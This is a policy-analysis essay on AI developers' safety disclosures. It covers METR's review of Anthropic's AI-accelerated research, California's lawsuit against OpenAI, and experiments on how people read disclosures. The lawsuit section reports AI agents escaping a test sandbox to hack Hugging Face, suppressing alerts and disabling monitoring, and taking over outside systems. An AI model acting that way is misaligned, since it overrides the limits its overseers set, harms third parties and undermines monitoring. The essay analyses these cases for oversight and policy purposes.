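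METR also based its overall judgment on other evidence, including interviews, staff surveys and material that Anthropic redacted. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Progress on vaguer work could be slower, since the index mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to check.

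How much of the acceleration AI caused is less certain. METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up their own work and made few fully autonomous contributions.

### Three measures of the speed-up

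In its August statement, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR's headline estimate compared the pace of progress with an earlier period. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 10. Without that extra help, the models would gain 12 points a year. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without the extra help. The earlier period also included some help from AI, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a figure higher than 1.7.

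METR's estimate of two therefore doesn't alone prove that Anthropic was wrong in August to say "not yet". The private version of the risk report is better evidence that the public version understated the speed-up, because it shows what Anthropic believed at the time.

In September, Anthropic voluntarily published a third kind of figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads work when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

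The 26% figure is weak evidence of how much AI has sped up research. If those tasks used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, with everything else unchanged, the same work would take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also collaborates on most of the rest, so the speed-up could be much larger. A journalist could accurately report that AI leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, that AI hasn't doubled the pace of research, or that progress has doubled, and each report would give readers a quite different impression.

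Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's report, gave another figure, an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. That could mean a speed-up below two or well above it, so readers couldn't tell from the estimate whether the company had reached its threshold.

### A threshold met in advance

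Before going public, a US company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, which includes a prospectus for investors. In the November 2 version of its S-1, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching the threshold its Responsible Scaling Policy sets for AI dramatically accelerating progress. In the November 10 version, it said the threshold should count as met. The Romanian report *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (Playtech.ro) describes both versions.

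Anthropic could say this without conceding that the pace of progress had already doubled, because its policy applies when it either observes or anticipates a doubling of the baseline pace. In the prospectus, Anthropic relied on anticipation, writing that its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

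A threshold that can be met in advance makes sense for this risk because better security and monitoring take months to build. A developer that waits until it has measured a doubling may start too late. According to Playtech.ro, the measures Anthropic must now consider include wider monitoring of its models, stronger computer security and more intensive searches for vulnerabilities.

However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test score. A developer could put off crossing such a threshold by forecasting slower progress, and nobody could prove the forecast wrong until later. Relying on expectations also spared Anthropic awkward questions about August. If it had said in November that it had observed a doubling, readers would have asked when it happened and whether the risk report had missed it.

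The forecast doesn't fully settle that question. If the policy in August already covered expected progress, Anthropic seems to have had good reason to declare the threshold met then, since its central estimate was just below two and it expected AI to become more useful. METR's finding that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold supports this. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further in November and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

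METR published its reports between the two versions of the prospectus, so they may have prompted the change. But Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had said on November 5 that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy. The share sale may also have prompted the change, because Anthropic had scheduled trading to begin on November 19 and had strong legal reasons to correct a doubtful statement before then.

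### What securities law and safety law ask

Going public was Anthropic's choice, and the company said that submitting its first draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission gave it "the option" to do so. Once a company goes ahead, the Securities Act of 1933 determines much of what it must disclose, including the main risks of buying its shares.

The test in securities law is whether a statement is accurate and complete on matters that are material to investors. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under *Basic*, whether an uncertain event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A 5% chance of losing half the company's value could therefore be material.

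SB 53 applies more narrowly, to materially false or misleading statements a developer makes about catastrophic risk or about following its framework. Faster research isn't in itself a catastrophic risk under the act, although it could bring one closer. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk in August was low, so the "not yet" sentence would be hard to challenge, even if it misled readers about the pace. The act also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The threshold wouldn't help a prosecutor much either, because it is part of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

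The same sentence would have been riskier in a prospectus. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine its apparent basis. An investor could argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" was such an opinion, given what the private report said. US courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A warning that Anthropic might be approaching its threshold was open to that objection once METR said the company had plausibly crossed it.

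Investors can sue a company over a material misstatement in its registration statement without showing intent to deceive. Federal law protects many forecasts by companies that are already public, but not those made in an initial public offering, so Anthropic couldn't count on that protection for its statement about future models. A single investor who bought $10 million of shares and lost a fifth of that could claim up to $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, and there may be thousands of investors.

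The website The State of AI argues that this liability makes a prospectus different from Anthropic's earlier warnings about AI, which also helped its brand. That is true, but liability also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can't easily sue over something they were warned about. For a lawyer, declaring a threshold met is the cautious choice however fast research is actually moving, so a prospectus isn't a neutral measurement.

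Investors may also welcome a doubling of the pace, which could mean better products sooner in return for some extra spending on security. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version, found that using AI to build better AI was the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed. Mowshowitz also thought the filing played down the danger. For a safety regulator, the faster pace mainly means less time to prepare.

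Google DeepMind's statements have been harder to reconcile. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. Both could be true if AI is contributing more while other sources of progress contribute less, and overall progress continues at the same rate. He may also have been describing newer developments, or speaking more loosely than he would in a written report. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the two statements alone.

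### What a reviewer with internal access can add

METR's comparison of the private risk report with the public one was arguably its simplest and most useful contribution. It revealed a difference that no test of a released model could have shown.

Internal access also let METR include models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. He considers these models decisive, because someone looking only at public ones could still argue that the trend hadn't changed. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's margin of error, so it can't settle whether the trend changed. But a company's best evidence about its current pace may come from unreleased models, and SB 53 doesn't require public reports on those.

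A reviewer inside the company still depends on the company for information. METR worked from data Anthropic supplied, and two Anthropic researchers spent considerable time collecting and analyzing data for METR. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and it acknowledged that it might be missing important ones.

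### Who pays and who controls publication

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL. The companies it works with give it access and free tokens, the units they charge for when customers use their models. METR says it uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. It is therefore less dependent on the companies than an auditor paid by its client, but it still needs them to invite it back. It nevertheless published a conclusion that embarrassed Anthropic shortly before the share sale.

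Control over publication was a bigger problem. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

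McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: the information was commercially sensitive, and publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is serious, because if one technique explains much of the speed-up, describing it could help every competitor. But both reasons favor withholding the same pages, so outsiders can't tell how much each one counted.

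Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. He may be right, though METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. METR also acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Readers can learn a good deal from the assessment if they trust METR. Otherwise, they have mainly the benchmark index, where the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.

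The terms of such reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the risk report, so it contained less that a competitor could use. A veto power can also distort the public record even when published reviews are unaltered, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks.

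### Ways to give outsiders more access

Anthropic has promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within the company, as part of a commitment to slow down AI development across the industry. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this but showed why such evaluators are a good idea. Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms of later reviews to differ from theirs. More access would help a reviewer reach a better judgment, but the public couldn't check that judgment if the company could still redact the evidence. Such access is also voluntary, so a developer with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

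In October, METR proposed questions about the acceleration of AI research that it thinks the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. It published them separately from its assessment of Anthropic, but one section of the assessment explains how the evidence there changed METR staff's views on the questions. Readers could compare a doubling at one company with steady progress at another if both companies answered the same questions, used the same baseline and counted the same kinds of progress.

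Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena could obtain the report despite the company's refusal to publish it, but Congress would need a new subpoena for each request, and lawmakers would need experts to interpret what they received.

A standing duty to give the unredacted review to a regulator would be more reliable. Anthropic's main argument against publication, that competitors would read the evidence, doesn't apply to a government office that keeps it confidential. The EU's AI Office already receives developers' full documents in confidence, while under SB 53 companies keep the unredacted originals themselves. A regulator with the full report could at least tell the public whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion, without revealing the techniques behind the speed-up. It would need staff who can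 judge research data, and it would have to protect some of the industry's most valuable secrets from theft.

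## California's use of OpenAI's published findings in court

Anthropic's agreement with METR let the company redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company has much less control in a lawsuit, because a court can order it to hand over internal documents and its opponents can quote anything it has published.

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without linking it to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21, although no law clearly required it to. California sued OpenAI on November 16, relying partly on OpenAI's reports about this attack and other failures. Developers could respond by looking for fewer problems or writing less about the ones they find. As of early December, there was no evidence that the suit had reduced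 testing, but it had been filed less than three weeks earlier.

### From a blog post to a complaint

Courts usually exclude secondhand statements as hearsay, but a plaintiff can use a company's own statements against it. A published finding can therefore help prove what happened and what the company knew. It also helps investigators decide what to ask for.

In a letter dated August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told OpenAI to preserve its records, specifying which ones with phrases from its announcement. OpenAI had written that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so they asked it to keep all materials on any evaluation of that kind. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined its subject partly as the events described in OpenAI's blog post.

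California served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

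### What the state claims

News accounts of the complaint describe two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models and let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The state thus objects to how OpenAI ran its tests, not to testing dangerous abilities as such.

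OpenAI's statements support these claims in different ways. The first two in the table come from CBS News, and the next two from the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

| What OpenAI said | What the state uses it to argue | Claim it seems to support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings over nearly a decade about AI-powered cyberattacks | OpenAI knew about the danger | Public nuisance |
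| Assurances that it tested under strict controls with constant oversight | OpenAI misled the public | Unfair competition |
| An October 2026 report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | The safeguards were inadequate and the assurances untrue | Both |
| A November 2026 research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | The risk will grow | Public nuisance |
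| The count of more than 80 incidents, given to investigators | The Hugging Face attack wasn't a one-off | Both |

The state also alleges that, before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI had admitted much the same in a technical report in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI seems to have published all of these reports voluntarily.

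The deception claim depends on the contrast between what OpenAI promised and what it found. If OpenAI had published the October report but never promised constant oversight, the state would have had less to call misleading. A cautious developer could therefore reduce its risk of such a claim by promising less, even if it tested just as much. This wouldn't help much against the nuisance claim, because findings alone can show that a company knew its tests were dangerous.

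California wants a court to order OpenAI to test safely. It also wants the profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every person misled, and OpenAI had misled 100,000 people, the penalties would total $500 million.

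OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the company denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe. The state points to an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June. No court has ruled on these claims.

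### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Neither claim is under SB 53, unlike the Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI. One likely reason is that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. New York's and Illinois's laws define reportable incidents the same way, but neither law was in force in July.

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: injury or death from theft of or tampering with a model, injury or death from loss of control of a model, or a catastrophe as the act defines it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, doesn't require actual harm.

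In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) are unsure whether the attack met every condition for this category. The models cheated on a test using stolen information, which could count as deception, but they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk looks hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm somewhat, and this attack did limited damage.

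Readers also disagree about whether the act's exception for some evaluations covers OpenAI's. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself.

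The October finding about agents that disabled monitoring may be closer to the fourth category than the Hugging Face attack was. It would still count only if the agents used deception and materially increased catastrophic risk. The public wouldn't know if OpenAI reported it to the state, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential.

A required report would also have revealed less than OpenAI's announcement. Arnold and Llerena write that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. OpenAI's post described how the models got out and what they were looking for. But OpenAI decided what to include, and the post left many of the lawyers' questions unanswered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape.

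Other disclosure laws have similar gaps. As CNA explained in September, public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules may not cover a developer that finds alarming behavior in a test.

### Whether such suits discourage testing

The clearest official pressure to test less came from the 15 attorneys general. Their letter asked OpenAI to stop all advanced hacking evaluations until it could show that it ran them in a controlled and responsible way. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called this one of the letter's key points. A pause makes sense if the tests endanger other companies, but the developer also learns less about its model. OpenAI nevertheless reported new findings about Astra's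 hacking abilities in September.

Lawsuits can also make thorough developers look worse. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 100 times, and one detects 80 of these incidents and the other 20. If a state asks both for a count, the developer with better monitoring will appear four times as dangerous. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

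Knowing about a danger can also affect a company's legal liability. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of a public-nuisance judgment against lead-paint makers that had promoted their product knowing it was dangerous. It is harder to prove that a developer knew about a danger it never tested for.

California's allegations against OpenAI include inadequate monitoring. NPR reported that OpenAI had admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If a court accepts California's argument, not knowing about a problem would be a poor defense. In the simplest economic model of a disclosure duty, by contrast, a firm can skip a test without penalty.

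Whether a developer saves money by not looking for a weakness also depends on how likely the weakness is to come to light anyway. Suppose it costs $5 million to find and fix a weakness, and there is a 10% chance that a plaintiff will later use the record against the developer, at a cost of $20 million. Looking then costs $7 million on average. If an undiscovered weakness has a 30% chance of causing an incident that costs the developer $100 million, not looking costs $30 million on average, so the developer looks. If the chance is only 6%, not looking costs $6 million on average, so the developer doesn't look. If nobody could use the record against the developer, looking would cost only $5 million, and the developer would look.

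Lawsuits are more likely to deter tests for problems that outsiders would rarely notice. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret by testing less. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. But if a model conceals dangerous knowledge during a test, there may be no victim to notice.

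Whistleblowers reduce this advantage of secrecy because they can reveal a problem that left no evidence outside the company. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI protect staff who report wrongdoing, and California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office has publicly asked for more information about the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

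Destroying records is risky once a company expects a lawsuit. The 15 attorneys general warned OpenAI that a court could penalize it for failing to preserve evidence. California's standard jury instructions also let jurors infer that evidence a party intentionally concealed or destroyed would have been unfavorable to it. But a duty to preserve records doesn't oblige anyone to create them. A nervous manager could still tell engineers to discuss a failed test by phone, which would make other teams less likely to learn from the failure.

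Developers may also have lawyers commission their investigations, as companies often do after ordinary data breaches, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the findings out of court. Less would then become public even if developers tested just as much.

California's complaint also gives companies a reason not to withhold information. It describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*. The state thus relies on OpenAI's publications as evidence and objects that they reveal too little.

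Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, thinks the exchange of evidence before trial might show exactly what happened, though a settlement could prevent this. It is unclear how OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. The 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI recognized its role only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

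### What developers have done since July

OpenAI published more about its failures while several states were investigating it. After the August technical report, it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. According to Reuters, the company promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents, though months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

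This suggests that the threat of liability didn't stop developers from publishing findings, but it doesn't show that they were eager to publish. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew but chose not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. The September framework followed within weeks, so bad publicity may have done more than the law to prompt it. OpenAI also cautioned that the six reports weren't a complete account.

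These disclosures all came before California sued, and none measures how much testing developers do. Legal advice is usually confidential, so a lawyer could be telling a developer to write less without outsiders knowing. Public notes such as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, which urged AI companies to plan early for compliance, reveal little about private advice. It would be a better sign of change if developers published fewer accounts of failures over the next year while outsiders kept finding failures.

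### Protecting reports without excusing carelessness

California's evidence rules bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after a failure to prove negligence or culpable conduct, so the state shouldn't be able to use OpenAI's stronger safeguards against it that way. The rule doesn't clearly protect a report that explains why the repairs were necessary. SB 53's good-faith exemption applies only to that law's ban on misleading statements.

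Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever uncovered them. Such reports would suit problems that several developers share, such as agents disabling their monitoring. They would be less useful when a regulator needs to make one company fix its test environment. Anonymity also couldn't have hidden OpenAI's role for long once investigators traced the attack.

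A stronger protection would stop the state from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, but let the state prove the same facts with other evidence. If OpenAI had filed its October findings under such a rule, California couldn't have quoted them. It could still have used Hugging Face's records, the Australian intrusion and OpenAI's public assurances. The company could report a badly isolated test at less legal risk, though it would still be liable for running the test. A company that knew about an incident and didn't report it, as OpenAI did with the wiki, would get no protection.

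Waiving penalties for the incident itself would go much further, because a developer could run a careless test, harm another company and escape a penalty by reporting it quickly. US aviation regulators limit this problem by excluding crimes and accidents from the waiver they offer pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation. A similar rule for AI might cover many of the 80 incidents, but probably not the attack on Hugging Face.

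OpenAI has asked for a wider duty to report. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposed on the company's behalf that developers be required to notify any organization whose security their models circumvent, if the models materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information. That requirement would have covered Hugging Face. A duty that applied to every large developer would also make an honest company stand out less. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip or weaken the assessment, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for it.

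## Experiments and field studies on how people read disclosures

Most readers have only what a developer publishes, although California's lawyers can demand documents that OpenAI never published. Readers without that power may therefore misjudge the results they see or draw the wrong conclusion when a result is missing. Researchers have studied both mistakes in experiments, and field evidence comes from two older policies, hygiene grades for restaurants and report cards for heart surgeons.

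The law required most of the restaurant and surgery disclosures, while researchers decided what people saw in the experiments. None of these studies involved catastrophic risk from AI, so applying their findings to system cards takes some guesswork.

### A market with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, recruited 330 people through the online recruitment service Prolific. Each person made 30 decisions: ten about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they learned straight away whether the answer was right. They were paid £2.50 for taking part and £0.10 for each correct answer, and received £4.40 on average, which implies about 19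 correct answers out of 30.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call "lemons" after defective used cars, only 15%, much worse than a coin toss. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers told participants that this share stayed the same throughout, but not what it was.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, which gave each system's accuracy score in tests, either about 90% or about 65%. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had learned from poor data and failed in use. The high score was therefore incomplete information, like many of the results in a system card. Participants with full disclosure also saw a rating of each system's data, which exposed every bad one. The researchers tried full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems, and that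 group had 30 people, while each of the other six groups had 50.

### What an ideal reader would do

Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of an ideal reader who uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence. If λ is the share of bad systems, the probability that a system with a high score is good is

(1 − λ) ÷ [(1 − λ) + λ/3].

With six bad systems, λ is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. Counting gives the same answer, because six of the ten systems have a high score and four of those six are good. A low score always means a system is bad.

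The ideal reader then compares delegating with deciding alone. A system with a high score in this market will be right 65% of the time (two-thirds of 90% plus one-third of 15%). Erlei and colleagues assumed, based on earlier studies, that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own. An ideal reader of average skill should therefore delegate to a high-scoring system when scores are visible. Without scores, a system picked at random would be right only 45% of the time, so the same reader should decide alone.

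| Bad systems out of ten | Good systems among those with a high score | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 23% | 34% | 0.3, possibly by chance |

The chances in the table follow from the success rates of 90% and 15%. The paper's expected payoffs differ slightly for the markets with three and nine bad systems, but they lead to the same choices. An ideal reader of average skill always delegates when there are three bad systems, but delegates only under full disclosure when there are nine.

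### What people did

The last column of the table shows that seeing accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems in all three markets, but much less when bad systems were common. This is partly because three out of four high-scoring systems in the worst market are bad. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may also have found the scores harder to use when more of them were misleading.

In the paper's regressions, the scores made up for nearly two-thirds of the accuracy people lost when the number of bad systems in the market doubled from three to six. Without scores, the doubling reduced correct answers by about 1.3 per ten decisions. With scores, people in the market with six bad systems gave about 0.5 fewer correct answers per ten than people without scores in the market with three. The paper describes the scores more favorably, as almost entirely offsetting the doubling.

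The scores also didn't help people decide whether to use an AI system at all. Participants with no disclosure or partial disclosure delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. They were right to delegate less as the number of bad systems rose, but they cut back far too little. They also learned little from thirty rounds of feedback. Those who saw only names overestimated the number of bad systems in the best market and underestimated it in the other two.

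Readers of system cards may similarly want to know which developer's model is safer and whether any of the models is safe enough. In this experiment, a simple score helped people compare systems but didn't help them judge whether the whole market was worth trusting.

Under full disclosure, people could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only about 58% of their decisions. They lost around 20% of what they could have earned, or roughly five correct answers out of 30, which implies that they got only about half of their own answers right. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or a lingering distrust of AI, but didn't test these explanations. The effort of finding the good system may also have put people off, because they had to move the cursor over the systems to see the ratings, and the one good system among the ten changed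 position every round.

Erlei and colleagues argue that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than exhaustive ones. That may be right for busy consumers, but their experiment gives it only limited support. In the one market where they tried both, people got 3.0 more correct answers per ten decisions with full disclosure than with none, but only 0.3 more with partial disclosure. When bad systems were common, people needed the detail that partial disclosure left out.

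The experiment measured responses to product quality rather than catastrophic risk. A participant who chose badly lost £0.10 and found out within seconds, whereas someone who reads that a model might help terrorists make a biological weapon can't avoid the danger by choosing a different product. Erlei and colleagues warn that people might underestimate the risk even under full disclosure if the bad systems were unsafe. The sellers were also simulated and couldn't skip a test or pick a flattering one, so the results describe how people read truthful information under a rule that no seller can evade.

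### How people read silence

Voluntary disclosure unravels into full disclosure only if readers treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested whether they do, in a laboratory experiment with 324 people at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report it truthfully or say nothing. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

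In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it, and a receiver who sees no report should guess 1. Senders with a 4 or 5 reported it about 95% of the time, but senders with a 2 did so only 44.5% of the time, and senders with a 1 did so 11% of the time.

Receivers lowered their guesses when the sender said nothing, but not by enough. In the basic version, where players kept the same role and got no feedback, receivers guessed 2.24 on average after silence, about half a point above the true average of 1.73 on a five-point scale. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would have guessed 3, so receivers made about 60% of the adjustment that the senders' behavior justified.

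Suppose buyers make the same error with five AI models worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. They will pay about 45 for a model whose developer publishes nothing, although such models are worth about 35 on average. The developers of the three best models still publish. The developer of the model worth 40 has little reason to, and the developer of the worst model gets about 45 instead of 20 by staying silent. Unraveling therefore stops before the second-worst model is disclosed, and buyers can't tell it from the worst, which may be the distinction that matters most for catastrophic risks.

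When buyers place too much trust in models with no published results, developers also have less incentive to test. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, a safe model sells for 100, and a test costs 3. Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that publishes only good results gains 61 from testing if buyers pay 20 for a model with no published results, but only 37 if they pay 50. The incentive is still stronger than under a duty to publish, where the same developer loses 3 by testing. The experiment therefore weakens the economists' case for voluntary disclosure but does not overturn it.

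The error was hard to correct. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten, receivers still lost about a tenth of what the best guess would have earned. They also kept making the error when they played as senders in some rounds or saw statistics on how often senders had reported each number. Receivers improved only when they learned the true number after every round. With that feedback, their average guess in the last 15 rounds was 1.50, close to the true average of 1.46. In the journal version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) therefore limit their conclusion to situations without repeated feedback.

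People who read about catastrophic risks are in this situation, because they rarely learn what a developer left out. Their task is also harder than that of the receivers in the laboratory, who knew that every sender had a number and could see that the message was blank. A system card has no blank space where a missing test should be, and the developer may never have run the test. I expect most readers of system cards to be less suspicious of silence than the receivers were, although specialists who know which tests to look for may be more suspicious.

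Some field evidence points to the same error. Film studios sometimes withhold a movie from critics until its release, and Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that audiences don't fully realize such movies tend to be worse.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie measured the effects of mandatory and voluntary disclosure using differences in when and where Los Angeles County restaurants had to display their inspection grades. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county was giving restaurants a card after each inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card. In the others, display was voluntary, at least until the city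 adopted the rule.

Restaurant inspection scores rose by 4.4 points where posting was mandatory and by 3.3 points where it was voluntary. Restaurants in the voluntary group may have improved because they expected posting to become mandatory, as it did in most of their cities within a year. The small gap therefore may not mean that voluntary disclosure works almost as well.

Customers responded to the hygiene grade cards. Before 1998, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once posting was mandatory, revenue was 5.7% higher than before the cards at restaurants with an A, 0.7% higher at those with a B, and about 1% lower at those with a C.

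Where posting was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie think customers may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection, which would have let restaurants with poor grades pass as ungraded.

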